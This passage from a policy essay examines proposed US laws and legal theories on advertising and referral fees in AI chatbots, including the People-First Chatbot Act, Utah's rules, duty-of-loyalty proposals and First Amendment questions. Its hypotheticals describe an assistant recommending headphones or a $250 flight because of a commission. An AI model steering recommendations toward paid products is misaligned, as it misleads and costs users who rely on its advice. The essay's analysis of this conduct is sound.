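The bill would make ChatGPT's present advertising system illegal because that system uses the conversation to choose the ad. It would still allow advertising in general, so an operator could show everyone the same ad.

The bill never mentions referral fees, but it may cover many of them. It defines an advertisement as any statement that promotes a product and that the provider displays in exchange for money or something else of value. If a user asks for headphones and the assistant names a pair because of the commission, the provider has used the chat log to choose an advertisement. If the assistant would have named that pair anyway, it is less clear that the provider displayed the recommendation "in exchange" for the commission. The definition also refers to payment between the provider and the brand,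 so lawyers would argue over whether it covers commissions that arrive through Shopify or another intermediary.

In July 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee introduced a federal version with the same three limits, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to committee. It would let the FTC and state attorneys general sue, and injured users could recover the greater of their actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation. If each matched advertisement counts as one violation, 1,000 users who saw ten each could together claim up to $100 million. A court could multiply the award by five if the violation was deliberate. The bill exempts chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject, so it probably wouldn't cover a headphone shop's own assistant.

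Utah already has a law on chatbot advertising, but it covers only mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, those chatbots have had to label advertisements and disclose the business relationship behind them, and their suppliers can't use what a user types to select or customise advertising for other products. The March edition of *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 18 state bills and laws and marks only four as restricting advertising: this law, another Utah bill that had failed, and two Hawaii bills that had each passed one chamber. The Hawaii bills mainly concern the use of chat logs for advertising. Most of the other 14 deal with children, self-harm or telling users that they are talking to a machine. A later edition of the tracker (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

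Other federal proposals have less to do with referral fees. One would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The ban would stop an operator from selling a patient's conversation to a clinic, but it might not cover a $50 fee for sending the patient there, since the operator may not have sold any data. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a bipartisan bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for some AI companies.

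### A duty of loyalty

Some law professors would regulate the relationship between company and user instead of the advertisement. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies which collect people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2021 for a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. Such a duty would forbid an assistant from recommending the $250 flight to earn its commission, even if the operator had disclosed the commission.

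Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to users if its shareholders depend on advertising. Their criticism is strongest where a duty of loyalty is vague. A court could apply a specific duty, such as never ranking by commission, without deciding whether the business model is disloyal.

Under American common law, an agent who acts for another person may not take a benefit from a third party in the transaction unless the person they act for consents. An AI shopping assistant that spends the user's money looks like an agent in this sense, though its operator will usually deny this in the terms of service or use them to ask for consent in advance.

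An August 2025 ruling by the UK Supreme Court suggests how a court might treat such an assistant. The court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers, and earned commission from the lenders, owed those customers no fiduciary duty, because the dealers were plainly there to sell cars. One borrower, whose dealer had secretly earned a commission equal to 55% of the total cost of the loan, still won under a separate law against unfair credit relationships. An operator that tells users its assistant works for them has a weaker case than the dealers did for denying a fiduciary duty.

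### The argument for banning referral fees

Congress banned referral fees in markets with reverse competition, where sellers court whoever refers the customer. The headphone market has never worked this way, because buyers compare prices and read reviews. But it could if users leave the comparison to an assistant, since a manufacturer may then gain more from raising the commission it pays than from improving the product.

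A ban would also be easier to enforce than a duty to give good advice, because an investigator would need to examine the operator's accounts rather than run paired tests. That advantage would shrink if the investigator also had to prove a referral, as under Section 8, or intent, as under the Anti-Kickback Statute. AHLA's *Blame It on the Bot* (2025), an article for health lawyers, warns that AI can make paid referrals look like objective clinical decisions. Under a rule against any payment that varies with the product recommended, the investigator would not have to prove a referral or intent.

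### Arguments against a ban

The mortgage industry has long complained that its ban on referral fees is an anomaly. The Mortgage Bankers Association points out that in almost any other business, a seller may reward someone for sending a customer. This is a reasonable objection to banning referral fees on headphones, because the user might lose $20 and can often return the product, whereas a mortgage borrower may overpay for 30 years.

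Opponents also warn that a ban would end free access. At the August 2026 rate of $1 billion a year, advertising brought OpenAI about 83 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and losing that would hardly force the company to charge everyone. The objection would be serious if advertising reached the $100 billion a year OpenAI wants by 2030, or about $83 a user if the number of users stayed the same. A ban limited to referral fees would still allow flat advertising fees, though they might bring in less.

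Flat fees, however, burden small businesses more than large ones, as Zocdoc's providers found. A small headphone maker that sells $5,000 a month through an assistant would pay $200 at a 4% commission. A flat monthly fee of $3,000 would take 60% of that revenue, but a far smaller share of a large rival's. Banning commissions but not advertising could therefore favour big brands.

An operator could also get round a ban on referral fees by buying a headphone maker and recommending its products, much as sellers of investments can own advice firms. In mortgages, the CFPB said that a lender running a comparison site may not take payment for ranking its affiliates higher. If the site gains only through the affiliate's extra business, the CFPB said this might be illegal, depending on the circumstances. A ban for assistants would therefore need a rule on ownership.

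In the United States, a ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. The government may restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The chat-log limits in the People-First bill look similar, since they also restrict using information for advertising. Winters and colleagues say they drafted the bill to survive such challenges. They could argue that a private conversation deserves more protection than a pharmacy's records, and that their bill also restricts other uses of chat logs.

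A ban on the payment itself is easier to defend, because it regulates a transaction and leaves the assistant free to recommend anything. Section 8 and the Anti-Kickback Statute have survived on that basis for half a century. An operator might reply that its choice of what to recommend is protected expression. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be expression, but it left open how far this extends to algorithms. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If a court applied the test for advertising, the government would have to show why labels were not enough, and the best experiment on labels in shopping chats was too small to settle whether they are.
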